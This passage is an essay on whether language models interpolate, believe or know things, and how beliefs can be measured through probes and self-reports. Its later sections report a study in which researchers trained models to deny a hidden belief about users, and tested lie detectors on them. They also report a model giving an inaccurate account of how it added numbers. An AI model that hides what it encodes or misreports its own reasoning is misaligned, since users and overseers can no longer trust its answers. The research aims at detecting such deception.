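Millière and Buckner describe a better sceptical position than the view of models as parrots. On this view, models produce new text and may have useful internal representations, but they succeed mainly by interpolation, on cases close enough to what they were trained on. They should fail at extrapolation, where the training text offers little or no support. The cipher experiments from 2023 fit this position well, since GPT-4 decoded messages much better when the answer was a likely piece of English. Cases in which a slight rewording changes a model's answer also fit it well.

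Tests with controlled training text are harder to reconcile with the claim that models only match patterns. In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on text with subjects and verbs side by side still made them agree when many words separated them. A model that copied the nearest familiar pattern should have matched the verb to "cabinet".

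Unsolved mathematical problems are a more demanding test, because they have no published solutions to imitate. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) adds that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also produced with AI.

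An overlooked paper might contain the answer to an obscure problem, but not to the Riemann hypothesis. The results also bear on the claim that the reader supplies a text's coherence. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. Proof-checking software accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it does not read meaning into fluent prose.

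A sceptic can still argue, perhaps correctly, that the new proofs combine known techniques and are therefore interpolation at a higher level. But much of human mathematics would then be interpolation too, so the word would no longer describe an important limit. Whether a case counts as familiar depends on how similarity is measured, and a sceptic who wants to predict failures has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

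The same models remain weak at some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

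If the interpolation view is right, we would expect models to reuse existing ideas. The weakness may also come from how models are rewarded in training. Software can check a proof, so developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts, but no program can determine whether a report identifies the point that matters. If this is the main cause, the weakness should shrink as developers find better ways to grade such work. Epoch's results don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly right.

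### Where limits on ability come from

For any task with written answers, one can define a function that performs it perfectly by giving a probability of 1, at each step, to the next token of a correct answer. Another function could give every token the same probability and produce gibberish. Both have the form P(next token | preceding tokens; weights), so having this form does not by itself limit how capable a model can be.

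Mathematicians who use language models seem untroubled by the description of them as token predictors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) still introduces a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and also as a function. That definition did not need to change for language models to become useful in research.

Real models do have limits, but for more specific reasons than that they predict tokens. Millière and Buckner mention proofs in complexity theory that transformers can't solve certain computational problems under given constraints, unless developers modify the architecture or the way the model runs. Those proofs depend on details of the transformer and wouldn't follow from its output being a probability distribution. Other limits come from what the training text contained, how large the network is and which outputs were rewarded in training.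 Researchers have to study a particular design or test a trained model to find such limits.

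## Can a system that computes token probabilities believe or know anything?

A model can answer a question correctly, even one nobody had answered before, and people may still disagree about whether it knows the answer. In 2022 Shanahan explored this disagreement through an everyday example. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says, "I think it's Burundi." Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, the imaginary assistant with the hidden preamble, and gets the same answer. She might say that both Bob and BOT knew Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in both cases.

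Philosophers usually take knowledge to require a true belief that isn't right merely by luck. If DeepSeek-V3 had drawn the correct date for Kalai's birthday by chance, few people would say that it knew the date. BOT's answer about Burundi is true and probably not a lucky draw, so the dispute is mostly about whether BOT believes anything.

### Bob, BOT and an octopus

When Bob answers Alice, he understands that a person asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He has some idea of what she already knows, and he means to tell her a fact. Shanahan calls this communicative intent and denies that language models have it, as did the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in a 2020 paper. BOT's model only continues a script in which a character called BOT answers questions.

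In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a thought experiment that Bender and Koller used to support this view. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages until it can imitate one of them, although it has never seen anything on the islands. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

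Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure. Scientists use patterns they can observe to form hypotheses about things too small to see, and a capable enough octopus might work out what kind of world would produce such messages. Othello-GPT did something similar when it developed an internal representation of the board from lists of moves, though those lists reveal much more about a board than small talk does about an island.

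Shanahan next argues that even if a bare model "knows" which words tend to follow which, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He calls confusing the two "a profound category mistake". For example, "little" is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

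This shows that knowing which words are likely to come next differs from knowing facts, but not that a system with the first kind of knowledge must lack the second. A student might predict what an answer key contains because she knows geography. Shanahan also wrote that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That is hard to maintain as a general claim, because Othello-GPT's predictions depended on its internal representation of the board.

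But Othello-GPT had no way to check its internal board against a real one. Shanahan's main argument is that someone or something can have beliefs about the shared world only if they can revise them in light of evidence from that world. Bob can do this by looking at a map, asking someone who has been to Burundi, or debating the matter with Alice. Wikipedia contains the sentence about Burundi, but "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech. Shanahan is willing to say that a language model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge as an encyclopedia does.

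The philosopher Grace Helton has defended a similar condition, that people have a belief only if they can change it when they meet strong evidence against it. A model might seem to fail this test because its weights stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that its internal activity still changes with the prompt. If a user pasted in a new treaty that moved the border, the model could answer the question about Rwanda differently for the rest of that conversation, though the next user would get the old answer. Goldstein and Levinstein compare this to forgetting, but people don't normally forget every correction by the next conversation.

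### Shanahan's ladder and the agents of 2026

In the 2024 note, Shanahan explained that "language models do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for the claim that "belief" is not always the right word for what a model's output expresses, even when it would be right for a person who said the same thing. In Shanahan's account, the word's original use is for a scene in which someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, walks over, looks inside, and then acts or speaks differently because of what they found. The closer a system comes to doing this, the fewer caveats the word needs.

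| System | What it adds | How Shanahan would use "belief" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | A function from tokens to probabilities | Misleading, though the model can "encode" knowledge |
| Simple chatbot | Loops that produce a conversation | Fine as loose talk, but not in the full sense |
| Model that also takes images | Visual input | With slightly fewer caveats |
| Model with tools | Actions such as fetching web pages or running code | With fewer still |
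| Robot, or character in a 3D game world | A camera and the ability to move things | Closest to the ordinary use |

Connecting a language model to images or a robot's sensors doesn't remove every doubt about whether the system believes or knows anything. In the 2022 paper, Shanahan pointed out that a model might report a dog in a photograph because the photograph shows a kennel, if dogs and kennels often appeared together in its training images. He also discussed SayCan, a robot that could clear up a spill. Its language model proposed actions, such as finding a sponge, and scored how useful they would be, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which were possible. A user might casually say that such a robot knew there was a cup nearby, but Shanahan thought a wise engineer might hesitate to say that it really understood the situation, especially if it could do only a few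 simple things in a controlled setting.

Most agents in 2026 are on the rung for tools, and many also take images. If a user asks a coding agent whether a file is empty, the agent can open the file and report back, as in a digital version of the scene with the pot. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that divide a job into parts, write code in several files, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believed the fault was in one file and changed its mind after the test.

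They also give three reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and post-training may produce a patchwork of habits that vary with the prompt instead of a coherent set of values. The first is a stronger reason to doubt that an agent has desires than to doubt that it has beliefs. The second has become weaker as products save memories between sessions. The third is still a serious problem.

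By Shanahan's own standard, "the agent thinks the file is empty" needs fewer caveats today than "BOT knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda" did in 2022. An agent with web search could also look up Burundi on a map. It would probably answer from its weights instead, but Bob would answer from memory too, and Shanahan's standard is whether the system can check. Shanahan still maintained in 2022 that a chatbot connected to Wikipedia would be very different from Alice, who learned language by living among other speakers. That difference is real, but it is less clear why it should decide how people use the word "belief", and Shanahan accepts that the word's use may change as people live with these systems.

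### Four ways to explain belief away

Deflationism is the view that no attribution of mental states to language models is accurate, and inflationism is the view that at least some are. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines common arguments for deflationism. Many of these arguments appeal to where a model's output came from. There are four types, because an argument can start from either how developers trained the model or how it works, and can conclude either that a mental state isn't needed to explain the output or that a mental state can't be the explanation.

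| Starting point | Conclusion: no mental state is needed | Conclusion: a mental state is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model reports feelings because its training text contains people's descriptions of feelings, so its reports are no evidence that it feels anything. | A model writes coherent text without ever having had to work out what another speaker meant, and understanding requires that history. |
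| Mechanism | Next-token prediction fully explains why a model appears to assert things, so beliefs add nothing. | A model may avoid "pain" in a game, but it only multiplies matrices, and pain requires a body. |

The argument that beliefs add nothing applies most directly to the Burundi example. According to this argument, the model printed "Burundi" because that token was probable, so nobody needs to suppose that it believed anything. Grzankowski and colleagues say such an argument works only if the explanation without belief competes with the explanation by belief, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and is also the better of the two.

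The first condition is hard to meet. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the movements of Bob's mouth entirely by the activity of his nerve cells, and most people would still say that he answered "Burundi" because he believed it. Both explanations can be true, because they describe the same event at different levels. Anyone who thinks that computing token probabilities rules out belief must accept that the activity of nerve cells rules out Bob's beliefs too, or explain why the two cases differ. A few philosophers, including Paul Churchland, have argued that human beliefs don't exist, but most critics of language models don't want to make that claim.

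This reply is convincing, but it shows only that a system can compute token probabilities and also have beliefs. It doesn't show that any system does both, since one can also describe a payroll program at several levels without supposing that it believes anything.

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't clearly prevent it from having beliefs either. Next-token prediction covers a huge number of tasks. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a logic problem, and a model might learn logic in order to solve it.

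On the second condition, Grzankowski and colleagues dispute the usual claim that an explanation without beliefs is better because it is simpler. They reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and these aren't. "It predicted the next token" would fit any output, including a wrong answer about Rwanda, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do next. But suppose a model solves a puzzle in which Sally doesn't see Anne move a toy, and the model has to say where Sally will look for it. If the explanation is that the model can keep track of what other people believe, we should expect it to solve many other puzzles too, and experimenters can test whether that explanation is right.

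But they go too far in suggesting that explanations based on training predict nothing. The training objective gives a reason to expect more errors when the right answer is unlikely text, and McCoy and colleagues found this with ciphers. A detailed account of training can therefore be informative, though the phrase "next-token prediction" alone is not.

An argument that a model can't have some mental state needs two premises: that the state requires some condition, and that the model doesn't meet it. Both are often doubtful. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," for example, assumed that a model can't represent what its readers are thinking because it never learned by communicating with anyone. But post-training rewards text that human raters like, and a model might learn to represent what readers want in order to produce it. A chatbot has no body, but researchers disagree about whether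 consciousness requires one.

### Why reports of feelings are easier to debunk

Grzankowski and colleagues think the argument from training is stronger when applied to reports of feelings. Human text contains many descriptions of loneliness, so a model trained on it would produce "I feel lonely" in a suitable context whether or not it felt anything. Here the explanation from training and the explanation from feelings plausibly do compete, and training fully explains the output without feelings.

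Human text contains many statements about both Burundi and loneliness, but a model seems to have to track different things to get the words right in each case. Internal states that correspond to where countries are help it answer a wide range of questions about East Africa, and on some accounts a belief is little more than such a state put to use. To write convincingly about loneliness, a model needs to track how people describe their own loneliness. Nothing in pre-training checks the model's sentences about loneliness against its own condition, so they would read the same if it had no feelings.

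This removes one piece of evidence for feelings in language models but doesn't prove that they have none. It also suggests treating "the model knows where Burundi is" and "the model is lonely" as separate claims. Grzankowski and colleagues recommend this too, because beliefs may require much less of a system than conscious experience does.

### When the answer changes with the wording

Another argument for deflationism starts from models' failures. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had memorised the questions. Similarly, if a model answered "Burundi" to one phrasing of a question and "Uganda" to another, people would hesitate to say that it knew the answer. Someone who knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda should also be able to say that Rwanda is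 north of Burundi. A 2024 study by Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A".

But failures have other explanations. In an old riddle, a father and son are in a car crash that kills the father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way many people miss the mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the ark. Both errors show that a familiar pattern can override what someone knows, and missing the mistake about Moses doesn't mean that a person knows nothing about the Bible.

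A few wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a belief, but a model that named a different neighbour for Rwanda in every conversation would clearly not have one. Whether a model between these extremes has a belief depends on how stable a belief must be. Grzankowski and colleagues don't offer a threshold, and probably no general one exists. Current models' answers seem fairly stable for well-known facts like this one. In Hua and colleagues' tests, rewording the instructions seldom changed the mark on a short factual question, though the mark also stays the same when a model is wrong every time.

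### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People often do this with machines. One of Shanahan's examples is "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which is harmless because nobody takes it seriously. Shanahan considers such talk a convenient shorthand, but warns that people may forget this when they talk about chatbots.

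Dennett's own view was stronger. In a 1981 statement quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), he calls any system that this strategy predicts well "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The view that this is all there is to believing is called interpretationism or interpretivism, and Donald Davidson also defended a version of it. According to Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, its boldest claim is that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and what that person believes. An interpretationist doesn't need to look inside a language model to decide what it believes. On this view, if Alice can best predict BOT's answers about African geography by assuming that it believes Burundi is south of Rwanda, then it does believe this.

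The drawback of interpretationism is that it makes belief very common. A chess computer might qualify as a believer, since its opponents predict its moves by assuming it wants to win. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a giant table, would also qualify if its conversation were good enough. Many people think such a machine would believe nothing, and an interpretationist has to disagree.

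In a 2025 book manuscript, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend attributing a full range of mental states to language models, though they take no position on consciousness. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they should use the same skill to recognise that chatbots answer questions too. Answering a question means acting on beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that a chatbot has answered one should accept that it has beliefs and intentions.

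This argument depends on its first step. People also say that a pocket calculator answers questions, and few would conclude that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever could reply that "answer" applies literally to chatbots but only loosely to calculators. But they would then need a reason to treat the two differently, and common usage doesn't seem to provide one.

### New names

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If this is right, BOT's output doesn't literally state anything about Burundi. Other philosophers think a model's words can inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text. Someone can refer to Burundi knowing almost nothing about it, because the name reached them through a chain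 of earlier speakers, and the same chain may reach the model.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the idea that a model's output could inherit its meaning from human writing, as a photocopied page does, without the model having any beliefs. They then consider names that don't appear in the training text, such as one a model makes up for part of a picture it has drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier speaker gave that name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald find the use of such a name easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its computations. If interpretationism is correct, this is evidence that the model has those beliefs and intentions.

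The argument depends on interpretationism, because someone who rejects that view can agree that the explanation is convenient and still deny that it is true. Millière and Buckner also mention a proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp that naming something new may need only a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind. The argument doesn't help with BOT's sentence about Burundi, because human writers have used that name many times and a system that works like a library could produce such a sentence.

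### Looking inside, and looking at action

Philosophers disagree about which facts determine what someone believes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers contrasts two versions of the problem of interpreting a stranger named Karl. Davidson's version starts from Karl's behavior, while David Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about him, including facts about his brain. For a language model, the physical facts include every weight and every number it computes, so researchers have far better access to them than to the facts about anyone's brain.

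Goldstein and Levinstein use both kinds of evidence. They first ask whether models have internal states that represent the world, testing this against several philosophical theories. Some require such states to carry information and affect what the system does, as Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board did. Others require the relations among the states to match those among the things they represent. Patel and Pavlick's experiment on this is especially relevant to the word "south". They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples of directions on a small grid. When the examples covered only northerly and easterly directions, it could still answer questions about southerly and westerly ones. It also adapted when they rotated the grid.

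Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, although they acknowledge contrary results, including one study in which a model's internal map of a city was incoherent. But most theories of belief also connect it to action. For example, someone in Rwanda who believes that Burundi is to the south and wants to drive there will head south. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such planning in games and in coding agents, but they consider the question open, mainly because a model's behaviour can change so much with the prompt.

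They suggest two ways to answer the worry about instability. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, but then it is unclear which entity would hold a belief about Burundi. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe, but then its answers are poor evidence of what it believes.

An agent's beliefs might also be stored outside the model. *AI Wellbeing* discusses agents that keep a written record of their observations and plans, and proposes that such an agent believes something when the record contains a sentence saying so. Anyone could then check whether the agent believed that Burundi is south of Rwanda by reading the file. The agent must also use the record to decide what to do, as these agents did, because merely containing sentences, as a diary does, isn't enough for belief.

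Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They take people's readiness to talk about chatbots' beliefs as evidence, though not proof, of what the word "belief" covers. Biologists similarly start from what people call plants when deciding which group of organisms the word refers to, even if they end up excluding kelp. Grzankowski and colleagues then borrow an undemanding account from Jerry Fodor, on which a belief is an internal state with a certain content and the right role in causing behaviour. A model in such a state would have at least an "F-belief", even if human belief involves more.

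One objection is that this makes the claim trivial, since anyone can define a kind of belief that models have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary invention. But a deflationist could accept that the state exists and still deny that it is mental.

### Pretending that the model knows

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the view that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. Mallory argues that people who talk to one are playing a game of make-believe, so they are not deluded. The chatbot's text is a prop that determines what they should imagine, as the carpet is when children declare that the floor is lava. When ELIZA printed a question about a user's family, the user was to imagine that a therapist called DOCTOR had asked it.

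Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was startled when a secretary who had watched him develop the program asked to be left alone with it, and he took her request as a sign of delusion. Mallory disagrees, arguing that someone who sincerely thought the program was a person would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. People cry at plays without believing that anyone has died, and the secretary may simply have wanted privacy while typing about personal matters.

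People can learn real facts by playing such games. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's account, but a listener can learn from it when to be at the cinema. Users of pocket calculators likewise treat the marks on the screen as answers to questions, and the answers are reliable because of how the device works.

Mallory admits that, on this account, a large language model differs from a simple scripted chatbot only in making a more convincing character. The account also doesn't cover people who sincerely believe a chatbot understands them, and there may be more of them now than in 2023. It also isn't obvious that Alice is pretending anything. She could say "BOT knew" as casually as she would say her watch is wrong, without imagining a character.

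### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief" for discussing what a chatbot seems to believe without settling whether it really does. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers as explaining that interpretationists define belief in exactly this way, but that he offers the definition only for "quasi-belief" and not as a theory of belief. In the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

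Chalmers admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the apartment, has quasi-beliefs about where the walls are. Congdon objects that the term also fits ELIZA, so it does little to explain what is special about language models, and that someone will eventually have to find out whether the beliefs are real. A model's quasi-beliefs can also reverse as soon as a user asks it to play a villain. Congdon prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer".

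Quasi-beliefs are easy to attribute, as the objection says, but the term was meant to leave open whether a system really believes anything. We can still ask how many quasi-beliefs a system has and how well they fit together. A Roomba has a few about one apartment, while a language model has a vast number about almost everything. Role play is a bigger difficulty. If BOT, while playing a villain, told Alice that Burundi was north of Rwanda, its behaviour could be interpreted as believing this or as pretending to. To choose between these interpretations we need a rule for interpreting behaviour, and Chalmers's wording does require an appropriate one. People judge what an actor believes by what the actor says and does outside the play, and they could judge a model similarly by asking the question again without the role.

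### What each position makes of the sentence

Each position gives a different verdict on "the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda", assuming that the model reliably gives this answer.

| Position | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Shanahan | Misleading for a bare model, acceptable as loose talk about a chatbot, and closer to literal for an agent that can check |
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | True, if treating the system as a believer is the best way to predict it |
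| Cappelen and Dever | True, because it answered the question |
| Lederman and Mahowald | This sentence is no evidence of belief, but the invention of new names is |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | It probably represents the fact, but whether it believes it is open |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | Acceptable if "belief" means an internal state with the right content and effects |
| Mallory | Literally false, but true in a useful game of make-believe |
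| Chalmers | It quasi-believes it, and may or may not believe it |

All of them could accept the same description of how the model computes its answer. They disagree mainly about what belief requires, so more detail about softmax or sampling would not resolve their disagreement.

Some of the verdicts depend on facts that researchers can discover. If a model's answers about Rwanda and its neighbours contradicted one another whenever the wording changed, interpretationists would have to give up their verdict, and even "quasi-belief" would stop being a useful description. If researchers found an internal state that encoded where Burundi is and guided the model's answers, travel plans and map drawings, Goldstein and Levinstein would have much of the evidence they are missing. Mallory's verdict would probably not change in either case, because it depends on what gives words their meaning. Mallory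 does allow that future systems might have real intentions.

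## Can a model's beliefs and reasoning be measured, or reported by the model itself?

In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute describe a language model they trained to assume every user is a woman and to deny assuming it. When a user asks it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it writes the feminine form "contente". When a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it answers that it has no information about their gender.

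"The model thinks the user is female" can mean three things here. It can mean that the model gives this answer however someone words the question, which is false. It can mean that a state inside the network encodes the user's gender and affects what the model writes, which the French endings suggest is true. Or it can mean that the model reports thinking so. Its final answer was a denial, but its chain of thought, the text it wrote before answering, included the words "I do know the user is female".

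For a fact like Burundi's location, all three would normally agree, so people rarely notice that they are different claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

### Token probabilities and degrees of belief

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a belief a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue against treating the probabilities a language model computes as its credences. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

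Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in a claim by asking it for a percentage, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, or looking up the probability it assigns to a token such as "Yes".

A percentage that the model writes is a random draw, so another run might give a different one. Counting answers over many runs avoids relying on a single draw, but the count depends on the temperature. In the toy example about the Moon, "Neil" comes up in 98 per cent of draws at temperature 0.5 and in 63 per cent at temperature 2, although the weights are the same. Experimenters could always use temperature 1, the usual setting in training, and sample from the whole vocabulary. Keeling and Street accept that this would remove the distortion, but point out that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

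Looking up a probability directly has a different problem because it gives the probability of a token, while a credence is a degree of belief in a claim. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Wording | "Yes" or "True" | "Sure" or "Absolutely" | "Probably" | "No" or "False" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Fincher direct Fight Club? | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club? | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
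| Fincher directed Fight Club. True or false? | 0.80 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The simplest rule is to take the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.70 for the first wording. But "Sure" and "Absolutely" also affirm the claim, and adding them gives 0.78. The probabilities of affirming and denying the claim add up to only 0.84, because irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" get some probability. Dividing 0.78 by this total gives 0.93.

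That last rule leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "Probably". Even if we ignore this problem, the rule gives 0.93, 0.80 or 0.83 for the same claim, depending on the wording.

Keeling and Street argue that if we averaged a model's confidence over many wordings of a question, we would need a reason to think the average tracks the model's credence. This seems right, but people's stated confidence also changes with wording, so some variation doesn't by itself show that a model has no credences. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have credences, but call the evidence inconclusive.

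The probabilities can still be useful. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, predicts errors fairly well, and a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer may need nothing more. But a model could produce well-calibrated percentages by imitating a well-calibrated person, so good calibration doesn't show that the numbers measure a belief.

### Four conditions for a belief inside the network

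Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't receive winnings and may have no preference for them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the network, where researchers can read and change every number. They set four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like.

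| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | It respects logic and survives rewording | It marks "Paris is not in France" as false |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | A probe trained on cities also works on the sizes of numbers |
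| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | If experimenters change its value for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model stops recommending an umbrella |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can test it only on uncontroversial statements, where many other properties correlate with truth. A probe might have learned to detect statements that most Westerners believe, or that are easy to check online. These properties are also fairly coherent, so requiring coherence as well doesn't exclude them all.

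Probes that separate true statements from false ones can fail on negated sentences. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained such probes to high accuracy, but their data contained no sentences with "not". Herrmann and Levinstein report that on a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences, even if they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

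In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) help explain the failure. They trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested the probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by the probability that it gives a true statement a higher value than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In layers 4 to 10 the score was close to zero, which means the probes almost always gave the false statement the higher value.

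A probe can be that consistently wrong only if it has found some real information. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would make this error, because a correct pairing makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and probes trained on plain statements classified the negated ones well. The network seems to process "not" between the early and middle layers, so a probe placed too early would miss its effect on whether the statement is true.

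Probe results also depend on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a low standard, but the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. To check that the pattern wasn't produced by the probes themselves, they also tested a network with random weights. Probes on the trained network scored a perfect 1.0 on one topic, while those on the random network scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

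Uniformity is harder to achieve. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on five-city lists like this one scored 0.82 on them, but a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. The network had therefore encoded at least some of the answer, in a form that the two-city probe couldn't detect.

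Probes also did badly on sums with several steps. This may not show that models lack beliefs, because a model that hasn't worked out a sum may have no belief about it, just as most people have no belief about 37 × 48 until they multiply. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact almost completely changed the pattern that the probes relied on, which is harder to reconcile with the model having beliefs. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to nine billion weights, and the trend Bao and colleagues found gives some reason to expect better results from larger ones.

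To test for use, experimenters change the model's internal state and watch the output. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its internal activity along the direction thought to represent truth, and measured the change in the probabilities of "True" and "False". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, agree that such interventions can change whether a model treats a statement as true, but argue that this doesn't identify a belief. People also accept things without believing them, as when a lawyer proceeds on the assumption that a client is innocent. An acceptance can guide action, cover many subjects and fit with a person's other assumptions, so it could pass all these tests.

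Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by stability. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the practical stakes change, while an acceptance may not. To find out which one a model has, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what it does, because a probe reading from a single kind of prompt can't show the difference.

### Detecting a model's lies

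A lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, so determining whether a model lies requires knowing what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this makes lie detectors hard to test. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still encode that the sky is blue, but it may also have come to encode that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

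So they trained 13 models of their own, including the one that assumes its users are women. The hidden fact appears in each model's chain of thought, but the final answer contradicts it. The model that assumes its users are women also used feminine forms in translation, which showed that the assumption affected tasks other than answering the direct question.

They tried four detectors, first on 31 models that they had only instructed or pressured to lie, then on the 13 trained ones. The scores below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and guessing gives 0.5.

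| Detector | What it examines | Score on trained liars |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | The intermediate text, which another model reads | 0.82 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | Internal activity after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
| Two earlier methods | Internal activity, or the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 and 0.52 |

The methods that don't read the chain of thought had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on the untrained versions of the same models, which lied only because a prompt told them to. These methods may have learned to detect signs of an instruction to lie, which the trained models never receive. The chain-of-thought judge had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose chains of thought revealed the hidden fact. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although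 a weak signal might still help an auditor who has other evidence.

### What models report about their own workings

Users often ask a model how it reasoned instead of measuring it, but the model's account can be wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that the sum must end in 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

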